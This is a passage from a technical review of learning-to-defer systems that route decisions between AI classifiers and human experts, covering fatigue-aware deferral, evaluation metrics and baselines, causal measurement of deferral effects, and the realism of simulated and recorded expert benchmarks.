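Saketos and colleagues also treat all errors as equally bad. If some are worse than others, reviewing the most uncertain cases may not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) makes this point about content moderation. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Reviewing one prevents an average loss of 0.5. Posts of another type do 5 units of good 80% of the time and 10 units of harm otherwise. Without a review, the best choice is to keep them, which is right 80% of the time, but reviewing one prevents an average loss of 2.

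### When reviewing makes experts tired

In the queue model, experts are as accurate on their hundredth case as on their first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In their system, FALCON, an expert's accuracy changes with the number of cases the expert has received, so each deferral affects later ones. This differs from the systems of Mou and colleagues, where accuracy changes with time, whatever the system does.

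A rule that only compares current accuracies can use up an expert's attention on cases the classifier handles almost as well. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the first 50 purchases in a session and 60% of the last 50. An analyst is right on 95% of the first 50 purchases they review and 70% of any after that. The usual rule defers all 100 purchases, because the analyst is more accurate than the classifier on each one, and the analyst gets 82.5 right on average. If the classifier decides the first 50 and the analyst the last 50, they get 92.5 right on average.

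FALCON describes the expert's accuracy after $n$ deferred cases with a curve in two parts:

$$w(n)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(n/n_p)^2 & \text{if } n\le n_p,\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(n-n_m)}} & \text{if } n>n_p.\end{cases}$$

The expert's accuracy rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ over the first $n_p$ cases as they warm up, then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is steepest at $n_m$ cases, and $k$ controls how sudden it is. With one set of example values and a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after 10 deferred images, and drops to 85% after 75 and to 72% after 100. The expert doesn't recover until the next session.

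Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that gets the most cases right over a whole session while keeping the expected share of deferred cases between two limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\text{decision } t \text{ is right}]\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\text{low}}\le \mathbb{E}[\text{share deferred}]\le d_{\text{high}}.$$

For coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. Training penalises any policy outside these limits, and the penalty keeps growing while the policy stays outside. The method uses reinforcement learning, which can account for how a deferral now affects accuracy later in the session.

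The table shows the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, in percent, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The experts are simulated, and all methods were trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test.

| Simulated fatigue | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 |

FALCON's advantage grew with the amount of fatigue, as would be expected if the system is using the curve. In a broader test with randomly drawn fatigue patterns, FALCON gained 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other datasets. Giving an earlier method a similar memory, but not the session-wide training objective, helped when the system deferred few cases and hurt when it deferred many. The objective therefore seems to matter more than the memory.

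The simulated experts' errors depend on how tired they are, not on the image. The experts therefore have no individual strengths for the system to learn. It can learn only which images are hard for the classifier and how tired the expert is.

Zhang and colleagues present one further test under the heading of real-world human studies, though its experts were simulated. The test took a decline measured in readers of mammograms, who found 78% of cancers at first and 66% after 100 readings, and applied it to simulated experts classifying images of colon tissue. FALCON again outperformed the other methods. This shows that FALCON can handle a decline of that size, but not that it works with tired people.

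### Is the fatigue curve realistic?

The mammography figures come from Cowley and Gale (1997). *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* analysed a self-assessment scheme for British radiologists and found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, add that these radiologists tended to miss more cancers but also raised fewer false alarms. The radiologists may therefore have become less willing to raise an alarm, not simply less accurate. FALCON's curve has only one accuracy figure, so it can't represent that difference. In fraud review, such a shift could raise or lower the total cost, depending on the relative costs of missed fraud and false alarms.

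The same 2014 paper reanalysed six laboratory studies and found no common curve for how performance changed as readers worked through cases. During a run of 100 chest CT scans, the share of abnormal cases that readers detected fell by 41 percentage points. Across 60 bone X-rays, that share hardly changed, while the share of normal cases they correctly cleared rose by 27 percentage points. Across 27 mammograms, readers improved on both measures.

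Evidence from routine work points even more clearly against a simple decline in performance. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate didn't fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one part of the study, two experts read the same mammograms in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so a run of easier cases at the end can't explain the drop in recalls.

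These experts chose their own pace and breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired. A deferral system that pushes cases to analysts may take away that choice, and the cases it defers are likely to be harder than routine mammograms. Fatigue could therefore matter more than it did in this study. Letting analysts choose when to pause is a sensible precaution that doesn't require a fatigue model.

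Individual differences are another reason not to assume the same accuracy curve for everyone. Mou and colleagues identified nine people, out of the 2,571 who labelled CIFAR-10H, who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. A system that assumed such a decline in everyone would take cases away from many people who were still doing well. A system that learned from each analyst's own verified decisions would avoid this, but it would need more data.

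### When an expert is unavailable

DeCCaF can handle an analyst's absence without retraining. A manager sets the absent analyst's limit to zero, and the next plan divides the cases among the others. Alves and colleagues point out that methods lack this flexibility if they fix a deferral cost for each analyst during training, because the right cost depends on who is at work. FALCON's limits also apply only during training. If it has learned to defer 60% of cases, it will keep deferring that share even when nobody has time for them.

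The classifier must also be good enough to take over when experts are unavailable. Suppose analyst A from the first example is away, and B could take both purchases. A classifier trained on all kinds of purchases might have a 0.75 chance of being right on the hard one, better than B's 0.60. A jointly trained classifier that had always left such purchases to A might have only a 0.50 chance, so the team would have to rely on B. Leitão and colleagues raised this fallback problem about joint training. A full queue causes the same problem even when everyone is at work, because the classifier must then answer every new query itself.

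An absence also adds to everyone else's workload. If accuracy falls with workload, giving A's cases to colleagues could make them less accurate on their own cases too. DeCCaF would not account for this because its accuracy estimates don't depend on how many cases an analyst receives. A team could allow for it by capping each analyst's caseload below the level where their accuracy starts to fall and leaving the remaining cases to the classifier.

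## Which measurements show that deferring helped?

A system can choose well which cases to defer and still be less accurate than its model alone. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested a small language model that reads reports of randomised medical trials and judges whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or did neither. The expert was a larger general-purpose model. On 1,218 test questions, the small model was right on 92.69% and the larger one on 87.52%. System accuracy was 93.35% when the system deferred the 10% of questions on which the small model was least confident, but 87.68% when it deferred 50%. A result at only one of these deferral rates would therefore give a misleading picture of whether deferring helps.

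Accuracy on the cases a model keeps can also mislead. Li's small model erred on 7.3% of all questions, but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. The published accuracies imply that the larger model got 167 of the other 243 questions right, while the small model would have got 179, so deferring them lowered overall accuracy.

### Deferral curves and the area under them

A deferral curve shows the system's accuracy at every share of deferred cases. To draw one, a researcher sorts the test cases by the rejector's score and gradually moves the threshold until the system has gone from deferring no cases to deferring all of them. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy and ends at the expert's. An accuracy-coverage curve is the same curve drawn in the opposite direction.

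The height of the curve depends on how much better the expert is on the deferred cases. Let $\beta(x)$ be the expert's chance of being right minus the classifier's. Then

$$\text{system accuracy}=\text{classifier accuracy}+\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\beta(x)\big].$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that two deferral rules have the same accuracy exactly when they have the same value of this last term. The rules can still defer different cases, and different numbers of them. Deferring 100 purchases with an average advantage of 20 points yields as many extra correct decisions as deferring 400 with an average advantage of 5 points, but requires a quarter of the work from analysts. Comparisons between systems therefore need equal coverage.

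The table shows three curves for Li's test, as system accuracy in percent.

| Questions deferred | Chosen at random | Least confident first | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.69 | 92.69 | 92.69 |
| 10% | 92.18 | 93.35 | 95.73 |
| 20% | 91.66 | 91.71 | 95.73 |
| 30% | 91.14 | 89.66 | 95.73 |
| 50% | 90.11 | 87.68 | 95.73 |
| 100% | 87.52 | 87.52 | 87.52 |

The area under the curve is its average height, so it gives equal weight to every deferral rate, including those that no team could staff. If straight lines join the points in the table, the area is 89.2% for confidence-based deferral and 90.1% for random deferral. Yet a team that can defer only 10% of its cases should prefer the confidence-based rule. It is more useful to compare the rules over the range of deferral rates that is feasible.

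Areas from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the models and dataset, as *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) warns. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) plots loss instead of accuracy, so a smaller area is better. It reports the area as a percentage improvement over random deferral, which makes the result easier to interpret.

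A curve drawn on test data also doesn't show which threshold a team would have chosen. Picking the highest point afterwards overstates accuracy, because that point is partly high by chance. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual remedy of setting the threshold on separate held-out data so that the system reaches a target coverage. Mozannar and colleagues draw the full curve on test data but mark the point where each trained system would operate.

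Moving the threshold can put some methods at a disadvantage, because a system trained for one deferral cost has a consistency guarantee only for that cost. Retraining it for another cost might give a better result. For a fair comparison, researchers should report whether they retrained each system or moved its threshold.

### What to compare the system with

The most important baseline is the model's accuracy without deferral. In one test by Montreuil and colleagues, with other models as experts, the classifier alone reached 92.9%. Their decoupled system reached 93.4%, but every other deferral method tested did worse than the classifier alone, and the best of them reached 90.8%. One method deferred every case, so its accuracy was that of the experts it picked.

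The expert's accuracy on all the cases is the other end of the curve. It matters most to an organisation where people currently make every decision, because it shows whether automating some of those decisions would reduce accuracy.

Random deferral tests whether the rejector picks cases better than chance. If the system defers a share $d$ of cases at random, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-d)\times\text{classifier accuracy}+d\times\text{expert accuracy},$$

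which is a straight line between the two ends of the curve. In Li's test, confidence-based deferral fell below this line at 30% and 50%. Deferring everything would have cost 63 correct answers, and deferring the least confident half already cost 61. Almost the whole net loss therefore came from questions the small model found hard, because the larger model did even worse on them. Random deferral sends only half of those questions to the larger model.

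Confidence-based deferral is a useful baseline because it ignores the expert. A learned rejector that can't beat it has gained nothing from the expert's past answers. The baseline is easy to beat when experts are specialised. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, it did extremely badly on images of skin lesions when the expert model had seen fewer examples of the classes outside its speciality.

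A perfect router shows the most that deferral could improve accuracy. It first defers the cases that only the expert gets right, then those where both are right or both are wrong, and finally those that only the classifier gets right. Li's larger model was right on 37 questions that the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small model got right, so perfect routing would add at most 3.0 points. At the 10% deferral rate, the confidence-based rule gained a net 8 correct answers out of a possible 37. Li released the small model without deferral, having decided to do so before the test because deferral hadn't helped an earlier version.

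A real rejector can't be expected to match the perfect router, whose choices depend on which guesses turn out to be right. Suppose some purchases look identical, and a classifier and an analyst each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Since a deferral rule can't distinguish these purchases in advance, any rule will be right 80% of the time on average. The perfect router would be right 96% of the time, because for 96% of the purchases at least one of the two is right.

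### Is the predicted expert accuracy correct?

The calibration error that Verma and colleagues used to compare losses is also worth reporting for a finished system. A team can compute it by sorting cases into groups by predicted expert accuracy and averaging the gaps between predicted and actual accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{predicted}_b-\text{actual}_b\,\big| .$$

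Suppose a system predicts that an analyst has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 purchases and a 70% chance on each of another 40. The analyst gets 51 of the 60 right (85%) and 30 of the 40 right (75%). The average prediction of 82% is close to the actual 81%, but the calibration error is 5 points because the predictions are 5 points too high for the first group and 5 points too low for the second.

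Calibration error is unreliable in small samples. Li measured the calibration of the small model's own answers and found an error of 1.7 points. In simulations, even a perfectly calibrated model showed an error of up to 1.8 points in 95% of test sets of the same size, so Li's result is not evidence of miscalibration. With only 100 deferred cases in five equal groups, and an expert who is right about 80% of the time, chance alone would produce an average error of about 7 points.

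Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A system that predicts 81% for every purchase in the example would have a calibration error of zero, but its predictions would not help anyone decide which purchases to defer. With several analysts, a team should also check the predictions for the cases each analyst received, because choosing the analyst with the highest estimate favours overestimates.

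### The effect on the deferred cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral as an intervention, like a drug or a policy. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the decision would be right if the model made it, and whether it would be right if the human did. The effect of deferring a case is 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 otherwise. The average effect on the deferred cases is

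$$\tau=P\big(m=y\mid r(x)=1\big)-P\big(h(x)=y\mid r(x)=1\big),$$

which is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's accuracy on the same cases.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 purchases and defers 100:

| Purchases | Number | Model right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Kept | 900 | 855 | Unknown |

Deferring raises accuracy on the deferred cases by 25 percentage points. The system makes 940 correct decisions instead of 915, so its overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. In general, the system's gain equals the share of cases deferred times the gain on those cases, so the overall gain can be small even when deferring helps a lot on the cases that people review.

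The analyst's 85% accuracy on deferred purchases is lower than the model's 95% on the ones it kept only because the analyst got the harder purchases, so the two figures shouldn't be compared. The average effect doesn't show how many of the model's correct decisions the analyst overturned. The average would be the same if the analyst fixed 30 of the model's errors and introduced 5 new ones, or fixed 25 and introduced none.

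The calculation requires the model's answer on every deferred case, which a team can usually get by running the model without acting on the result. If only overall accuracies are available, dividing the system's gain by the share deferred gives the same figure. Neither method shows how the human would have done on the 900 kept purchases, so a large effect doesn't prove that the system deferred the right number.

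Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. They set thresholds on held-out data for coverage levels from 10% to 90%. The table shows results at 90% coverage for the most accurate method on three of the real datasets.

| Data | Human alone | Model alone | System | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 95.8% | 93.9% | 96.5% | About 27 points |
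| Hate speech | 90.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% | About 30 points |
| Galaxy Zoo | 74.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% | About 10 points |

On hate speech, the system matched the accuracy of human review while people judged only about a tenth of the posts. At 70% coverage, the system deferred three times as many cases, which raised its accuracy to 93.0% even though the effect fell to 17 points. Choosing the coverage with the largest effect would therefore have been a mistake.

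On Galaxy Zoo, deferring 10% of the images raised accuracy by one percentage point, but the effect, with a p-value of about 0.036, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests across all methods, datasets and coverage levels, so their threshold for significance was 0.05/665, or about 0.000075. Their conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation here goes further than the evidence, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. A team that planned one test of one system would not need so strict a threshold, but these results come from the best of seven methods, so some correction is necessary. The one-point gain isn't separate evidence of a benefit, because it is the same uncertain effect on the deferred images, multiplied by the share of images deferred.

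A large effect can also be a sign of a bad model. On chest X-rays, one jointly trained system showed an effect of 89 points at 90% coverage. But across all the X-rays, the humans were 36 points more accurate than its classifier, and only 2 to 4 points more accurate than the classifiers of five other methods. If a jointly trained classifier is weak on the cases it normally defers, the human's advantage looks larger than it would against a classifier trained to work alone. In the fraud example, such a classifier might get 75 of the 100 deferred purchases right instead of 60, which would reduce the analyst's advantage from 25 points to 10.

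The same subtraction works within groups, and Palomba and colleagues found different effects for male and female patients.

### When the model's answers are missing

Sometimes an evaluator can't see what the model would have answered on the deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, or its owner may refuse to share those answers with an outside auditor. Conversely, a hospital that gives some of its doctors' cases to a model no longer knows what the doctors would have decided on them.

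Regression discontinuity, a method from economics and the social sciences, uses the cases near the deferral threshold. Suppose a system defers every purchase with a deferral score of at least 0.70. Purchases that score 0.69 and 0.71 should be much alike, but the model decides one and a human the other. If $K$ is the score, $\kappa$ the threshold and $T$ equals 1 when the final decision is right, the effect at the threshold is

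$$\tau_{\text{RD}}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]\;-\;\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k].$$

An analyst fits one line to the results just below the threshold and another to those just above it, giving the most weight to the cases closest to the threshold. The gap between the two lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of deferring. If the threshold is 0.70, and the model's line is at 72% there and the human's is at 78%, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

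This figure doesn't measure the effect for purchases that score 0.95, where the human might be 40 points better, or 0.20, where the human might be worse. The average effect on all the deferred cases could still be 25 points. With no deferral cost, the effect at the best threshold should be close to zero, because the model and the human are equally good there. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that the threshold is well placed, even if deferral helps a great deal overall.

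The sign of the estimate shows whether the system should defer more or less. On the synthetic data, the effect was −36 points at 20% coverage, where the system deferred too much, and +49 points at 60%, where it deferred too little. Accuracy peaked at 40%. Most estimates on the real datasets were not significant, partly because few test cases lay near the threshold. On hate speech, one method had a significant effect of +35 points at 90% coverage, and deferring more did raise accuracy, from 90.8% to 92.3% at 80% coverage.

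The method assumes that neither party's accuracy would jump at the threshold if that party decided the cases on both sides of it. This could fail if people try harder on cases they know the model has deferred. Nobody can verify the assumption directly, but three checks can cast doubt on it:

- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold, which could happen if customers learned how to influence their scores.
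- Features fixed before the decision, such as the purchase amount, should be similar on both sides.
- The same calculation at false thresholds, where the decision-maker doesn't change, should usually find no effect.

Galaxy Zoo failed the checks on the number of cases and on false thresholds. Most of its scores were close to one value, so images with nearly the same score could be quite different.

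Learning about cases far from the threshold requires more data. A team that has used different thresholds at different times can estimate effects between them under further assumptions. It would also help to have analysts judge a random sample of purchases, as in the remedy for the gift-card problem. Their judgments need not change any customer's outcome, because the model's decision can still stand.

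### Workload and teams of experts

Palomba and colleagues assume that sending one case to a human doesn't affect the outcome of another, which statisticians call *no interference*. This assumption fails if extra cases make analysts tired or rushed. Suppose deferring one more purchase improves its chance of a correct decision by 10 points but lowers the analyst's accuracy on 100 others by 0.2 points each. The team can expect to gain 0.1 correct decisions on that purchase and lose 0.2 on the others, for a net loss of 0.1.

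Tests that use recorded answers can't detect whether workload affects people's accuracy. The answers are fixed before the experiment, so an annotator appears equally accurate whether the system defers 5% of the cases or 95%. This limits every deferral curve drawn from recorded answers, most seriously at deferral rates that would give people a very different workload from the one they had when they answered.

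Interference matters less if a live system only needs to be compared with full automation. The analysts' results already reflect their actual workload, and the model's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases they receive. The measured effect is valid for that workload, but not necessarily for a higher or lower one. A hospital would find it harder to compare the system with its earlier, fully human process, because its doctors may have been more or less accurate when they handled every case.

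The framework also covers only one human expert, and Palomba and colleagues leave systems that choose among several to future work. The basic subtraction still works for a team as a whole. If analysts get 85 of 100 deferred purchases right and the model gets 60, the team's advantage is 25 percentage points. But this doesn't show whether the system chose the right analyst for each purchase, because nobody knows what the others would have answered. Evaluators could test this by having several analysts judge the same sample, then comparing the system's choices with random assignment within the same workload limits. Regression discontinuity is also more complicated with several experts, since a small change in the scores can move a case from one analyst to another as well as from the model to a human.

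### What a fair offline report should contain

A report on a test with recorded answers should include:

1. **The source of the answers.** It should say who supplied the ground truth and who acted as the expert. On Galaxy Zoo, the expert's answer was one of the 30 that determined the correct label, which favours the expert slightly.
2. **The coverage.** The target should come from held-out data, and the report should give the coverage actually reached on the test data along with the full deferral curve.
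3. **The baselines.** At the same coverage, these are random deferral, confidence-based deferral and a perfect router. The report should also give the accuracy of the expert alone and of a classifier trained to work alone.
4. **Results on the deferred set.** The number of cases, both parties' accuracy on them, and how many errors the expert fixed and introduced.
5. **Calibration of predicted expert accuracy.** This should include the number of cases in each group and, for a team, separate results for each expert.
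6. **Uncertainty about the differences.** Separate intervals for two systems don't show how uncertain the gap between them is. Li resampled whole articles, because questions about the same article are not independent. A fraud team could resample customers in the same way.
7. **Everything the researchers tried.** The report should list all the methods and coverage levels tested, and any earlier use of the test data. Li registered the main success criteria before the model made any test predictions, and disclosed that an earlier model had already used the same test set.
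8. **The workload behind the human answers.** Readers need to know how many cases each person judged, how quickly, and whether the proposed system would ask for more.

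## How closely do benchmarks and trials resemble real work?

A deferral curve depends on the human answers used to compute it, and in many tests a computer program simulated those answers. Other tests reuse labels that people gave earlier, often for a different purpose. A few use decisions that clinicians made in routine care. Randomised trials, which assign cases at random to the new system or the old process, are rare. The table orders this evidence from least to most realistic.

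| Evidence | What is real | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts | Usually only the cases | Whether a method can find a pattern of strengths that the researchers built in | Whether people have such patterns |
| Recorded labels | The cases and people's answers | Whether real answers contain a pattern the method can use | How people would answer deferred cases |
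| Retrospective clinical data | The cases, professional decisions and often later outcomes | How a system would have done if clinicians had decided exactly as before | Whether they would decide as before |
| Randomised trial | The whole process | The effect of introducing the system in that setting | Which part of the system caused the effect |

### Experts defined by class

The most common simulated expert labels CIFAR-10 photographs, and is perfect on some of the ten classes and guesses on the rest. An expert who is perfect on five classes is therefore right on 55% of images, since it gets all of one half right and a tenth of the other. Ramgolam and colleagues made their experts always wrong outside their classes, which gives a system an even clearer signal. The dog experts in *When More Experts Hurt* follow a milder version of this pattern, and some variants gave them overlapping specialities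 or unequal accuracy. But in every variant, an expert's chance of being right depends only on the class.

This design favours methods that recognise classes, which image classifiers already do well. To route a photograph to an expert on cats and dogs, a rejector only has to detect that it probably shows one or the other, which is easier than telling them apart.

People's errors may depend on something other than the class, such as image quality. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, half the photographs in every class are blurred, and the classifier is right on 80% of both kinds. The expert's accuracy is 77.5% on every class, so a rejector that uses only the class never defers, and the system is right 80% of the time. A rejector that detects blur would defer the sharp photographs and raise the system's accuracy to 87.5%. A benchmark with experts whose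 accuracy depends only on the class can't show which methods can learn to do this.

Researchers also choose how good the expert and the classifier are. Ramgolam and colleagues used a small network with 76.3% accuracy because a stronger one would have left little to defer. They also looked for an expert strength at which deferral would be useful. The table shows how much this choice matters, and its last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone.

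| Classes the expert always gets right | Expert's accuracy | Best system that adapts to each expert | System that treats all experts alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | −0.9 | −11.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | +4.9 | −3.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | +12.9 | +9.3 |

The main experiments used the strongest of these experts. The losses with weak experts are failures of training, since a system can always avoid them by leaving every case to its classifier. A team that reads only the last row would expect a large gain from deferral, but might gain nothing from the same method with its own staff.

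Some evaluations assume that the human is never wrong. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, calculated an overall score by assuming that every deferred patient is diagnosed correctly. They also reported the share of patients deferred, which readers need because a system that defers everyone would get a perfect score under this assumption. Suppose a model alone is right on 88% of patients, and a deferral system keeps 70% of patients, is right on 90% of those, and sends the rest to doctors. The system's accuracy is 93% if the doctors are always right, but 87% if they are right on 80% of the deferred patients, which is slightly worse than using the model alone.

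### FiFAR and its synthetic fraud analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) built a fraud dataset to replace class-based experts with more varied ones. They also objected to simulating an expert with a second machine-learning model, as Madras and colleagues did. If the model and the simulated expert use the same algorithm and mostly the same information, the two may agree far more often than a model and a person would.

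FiFAR contains applications to open a bank account. A program generated them from anonymised records of a real bank, so they keep some difficulties of the real task, such as rare fraud and patterns that change from month to month. All 50 analysts are synthetic. For each application, a formula sets an analyst's chance of making each kind of error:

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{legitimate})=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha z),\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{fraud})=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha z).$$

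Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $z$ is a weighted sum of the application's features and a fraud model's score, scaled by the size of the weights. The numbers $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the analyst's basic error rates, and $\alpha$ sets how much they vary between applications. A high $z$ means that the application looks innocent to this analyst. With $\beta_0=-2$, $\beta_1=-1$ and $\alpha=1$, the error rates are:

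| How the application looks to the analyst | Chance of rejecting it if legitimate | Chance of accepting it if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious ($z=-1$) | 27% | 12% |
| Neutral ($z=0$) | 12% | 27% |
| Innocent ($z=1$) | 5% | 50% |

Each analyst weights the features differently, so the same application can look legitimate to one and suspicious to another. A standard analyst relies on about twelve features and the model's score. Other groups follow the score closely, use fewer features, or wrongly reject older applicants more often. The groups have similar overall error rates, so a system has to learn more than which analysts are best on average.

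The dataset also imitates how a fraud team works. A model flags the riskiest applications for review and accepts the rest. Each analyst can handle a limited number of cases per batch, and some are absent. The training data contain one analyst's decision per case, while the test data contain every analyst's, so a researcher can check the result of assigning any case to any analyst. In the version with 30,000 cases, 50 analysts each decide every case, which makes 1.5 million decisions. At two minutes each, real analysts would need 50,000 hours. The simulation also supplies the true label of every rejected application, which a real bank would never learn.

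But the formula has no term for workload, so a synthetic analyst is as accurate with a hundred alerts as with ten. FiFAR can test whether a system respects capacity limits, but not whether those limits protect accuracy. Because most of the analysts respond to the model's score, the dataset combines deferral with advice.

*A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, a later article by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, reports that the synthetic analysts resemble real experts in how consistent they are and how often they agree with each other. This supports using them, but two teams whose members agree equally often can still make mistakes on different kinds of case. The article also reports that the ranking of deferral methods varied significantly with the experts available, so results from a single simulated team are weak evidence for choosing between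 methods.

To test DeCCaF, the batch-assignment method described earlier, Alves and colleagues generated synthetic analysts with a similar formula. They also required each analyst's decisions to cost less on average than rejecting every flagged application, reasoning that a worse analyst would harm the team under random assignment. A real manager can't be sure that everyone on the team meets this condition.

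### What changes with recorded answers

Using recorded answers from real people avoids having to simulate their errors, but suitable records are scarce. To test a system with several experts, researchers need to know who gave each answer, and they need many answers from each person and everyone's answer on every test case. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two suitable public datasets of real people's answers. One had 4,374 chest X-rays and 22 experts. The other had 1,471 tweets labelled for hate speech or offensive language by 170 crowdworkers, who each labelled about 87 tweets. If a worker is right 80% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 87 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and estimates for particular kinds of tweet are far less certain.

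MiceBone comes closer to a stable team. It contains 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres, which annotators sorted by whether the fibres run in similar directions. Only eight of the 79 professional annotators labelled every image, and these eight serve as the experts. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue labelled by three pathologists, with accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%. *When More Experts Hurt* left out the most accurate pathologist as nearly perfect and used the other two. Its Chaoyang teams of four, six or eight experts add simulated experts to these two. The finding that extra experts made the standard systems worse is therefore evidence about real annotators on MiceBone, but not on Chaoyang.

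Mozannar and colleagues tested the same methods on simulated and recorded answers. The table compares the accuracy achieved with their new loss to that of the better of two simple baselines. One baseline defers based on confidence, and the other compares separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the human.

| Task | Human answers | New loss | Better simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes | Simulated | 79.5% | 74.7% |
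| CIFAR-10H photographs | Recorded | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hate speech | Recorded | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted photographs | Recorded | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | Recorded | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | Recorded | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The new loss function gained 4.8 points with the simulated expert. On nine tasks with recorded answers, the difference ranged from −1.0 to +0.8 points. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method produced a team that beat the human alone. These results aren't perfectly comparable, because the simulated test used a small network trained from scratch, while most of the others used pretrained networks, which had less room for improvement. Still, the gap is a good reason to discount large gains that researchers have shown only with class-based experts. Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend trying the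 comparison of confidence estimates first.

The people who labelled these datasets also worked under different conditions from people in a deferral system. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw ordinary photographs one after another, and the Galaxy Zoo volunteers classified galaxies for astronomers. Neither group was told that a model had deferred the images to them.

Newer datasets record more of the interaction. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) contains assessments of 324 past chest X-ray cases by 227 professional radiologists, who received different information under different conditions. Researchers can therefore check whether an answer given under one condition predicts answers under another. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users with different levels of expertise who accept or override a model's recommendation.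 Such a benchmark can reveal faults in an evaluation method, but its results depend on assumptions about how users react.

### When the expert helped to set the right answer

Many recorded datasets have no independent ground truth, so researchers use the majority label. If the expert being scored was one of the voters, the score is too high. Suppose three annotators choose independently between two labels. An annotator disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues chose the other label. If all three guess at random, each will therefore match the majority 75% of the time, even though a random guess is correct only half the time.

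For three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the probability that the other two both disagree with a given annotator is

$$0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16,$$

so the annotator's measured accuracy is 84%. A classifier that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, has no vote. It matches the majority, which is right 89.6% of the time, in

$$0.8\times0.896+0.2\times0.104=73.8\%$$

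of cases. The annotator appears to be ten points better than the classifier, although they are equally accurate. A system trained on these labels would learn to defer far too often, and the evaluation would count the needless deferrals as successes.

In this example, leaving the expert out of the vote makes the comparison fair, because both parties would then score 73.8% against a separate panel of three. Both scores are too low because the panel makes mistakes, a problem that larger panels, such as Galaxy Zoo's, reduce. A classifier trained on majority labels can also score too high, because it can learn the annotators' shared mistakes, which then count as correct.

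The datasets differ in whether the experts being evaluated also helped set the correct labels. In CIFAR-10H, the ground truth is the original CIFAR-10 label, which the labellers did not help set. For hate speech, Mozannar and colleagues used the consensus as the ground truth and a randomly chosen annotator as the expert. Accounts of the chest X-ray data conflict. Mozannar and colleagues list the same random-annotator design, while Alves and colleagues describe a separate team of three radiologists who set the correct label. For Chaoyang, the third pathologist's 99% accuracy could reflect exceptional skill, or it could mean that this pathologist's labels largely determined the ground truth.

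### Replaying decisions from clinical practice

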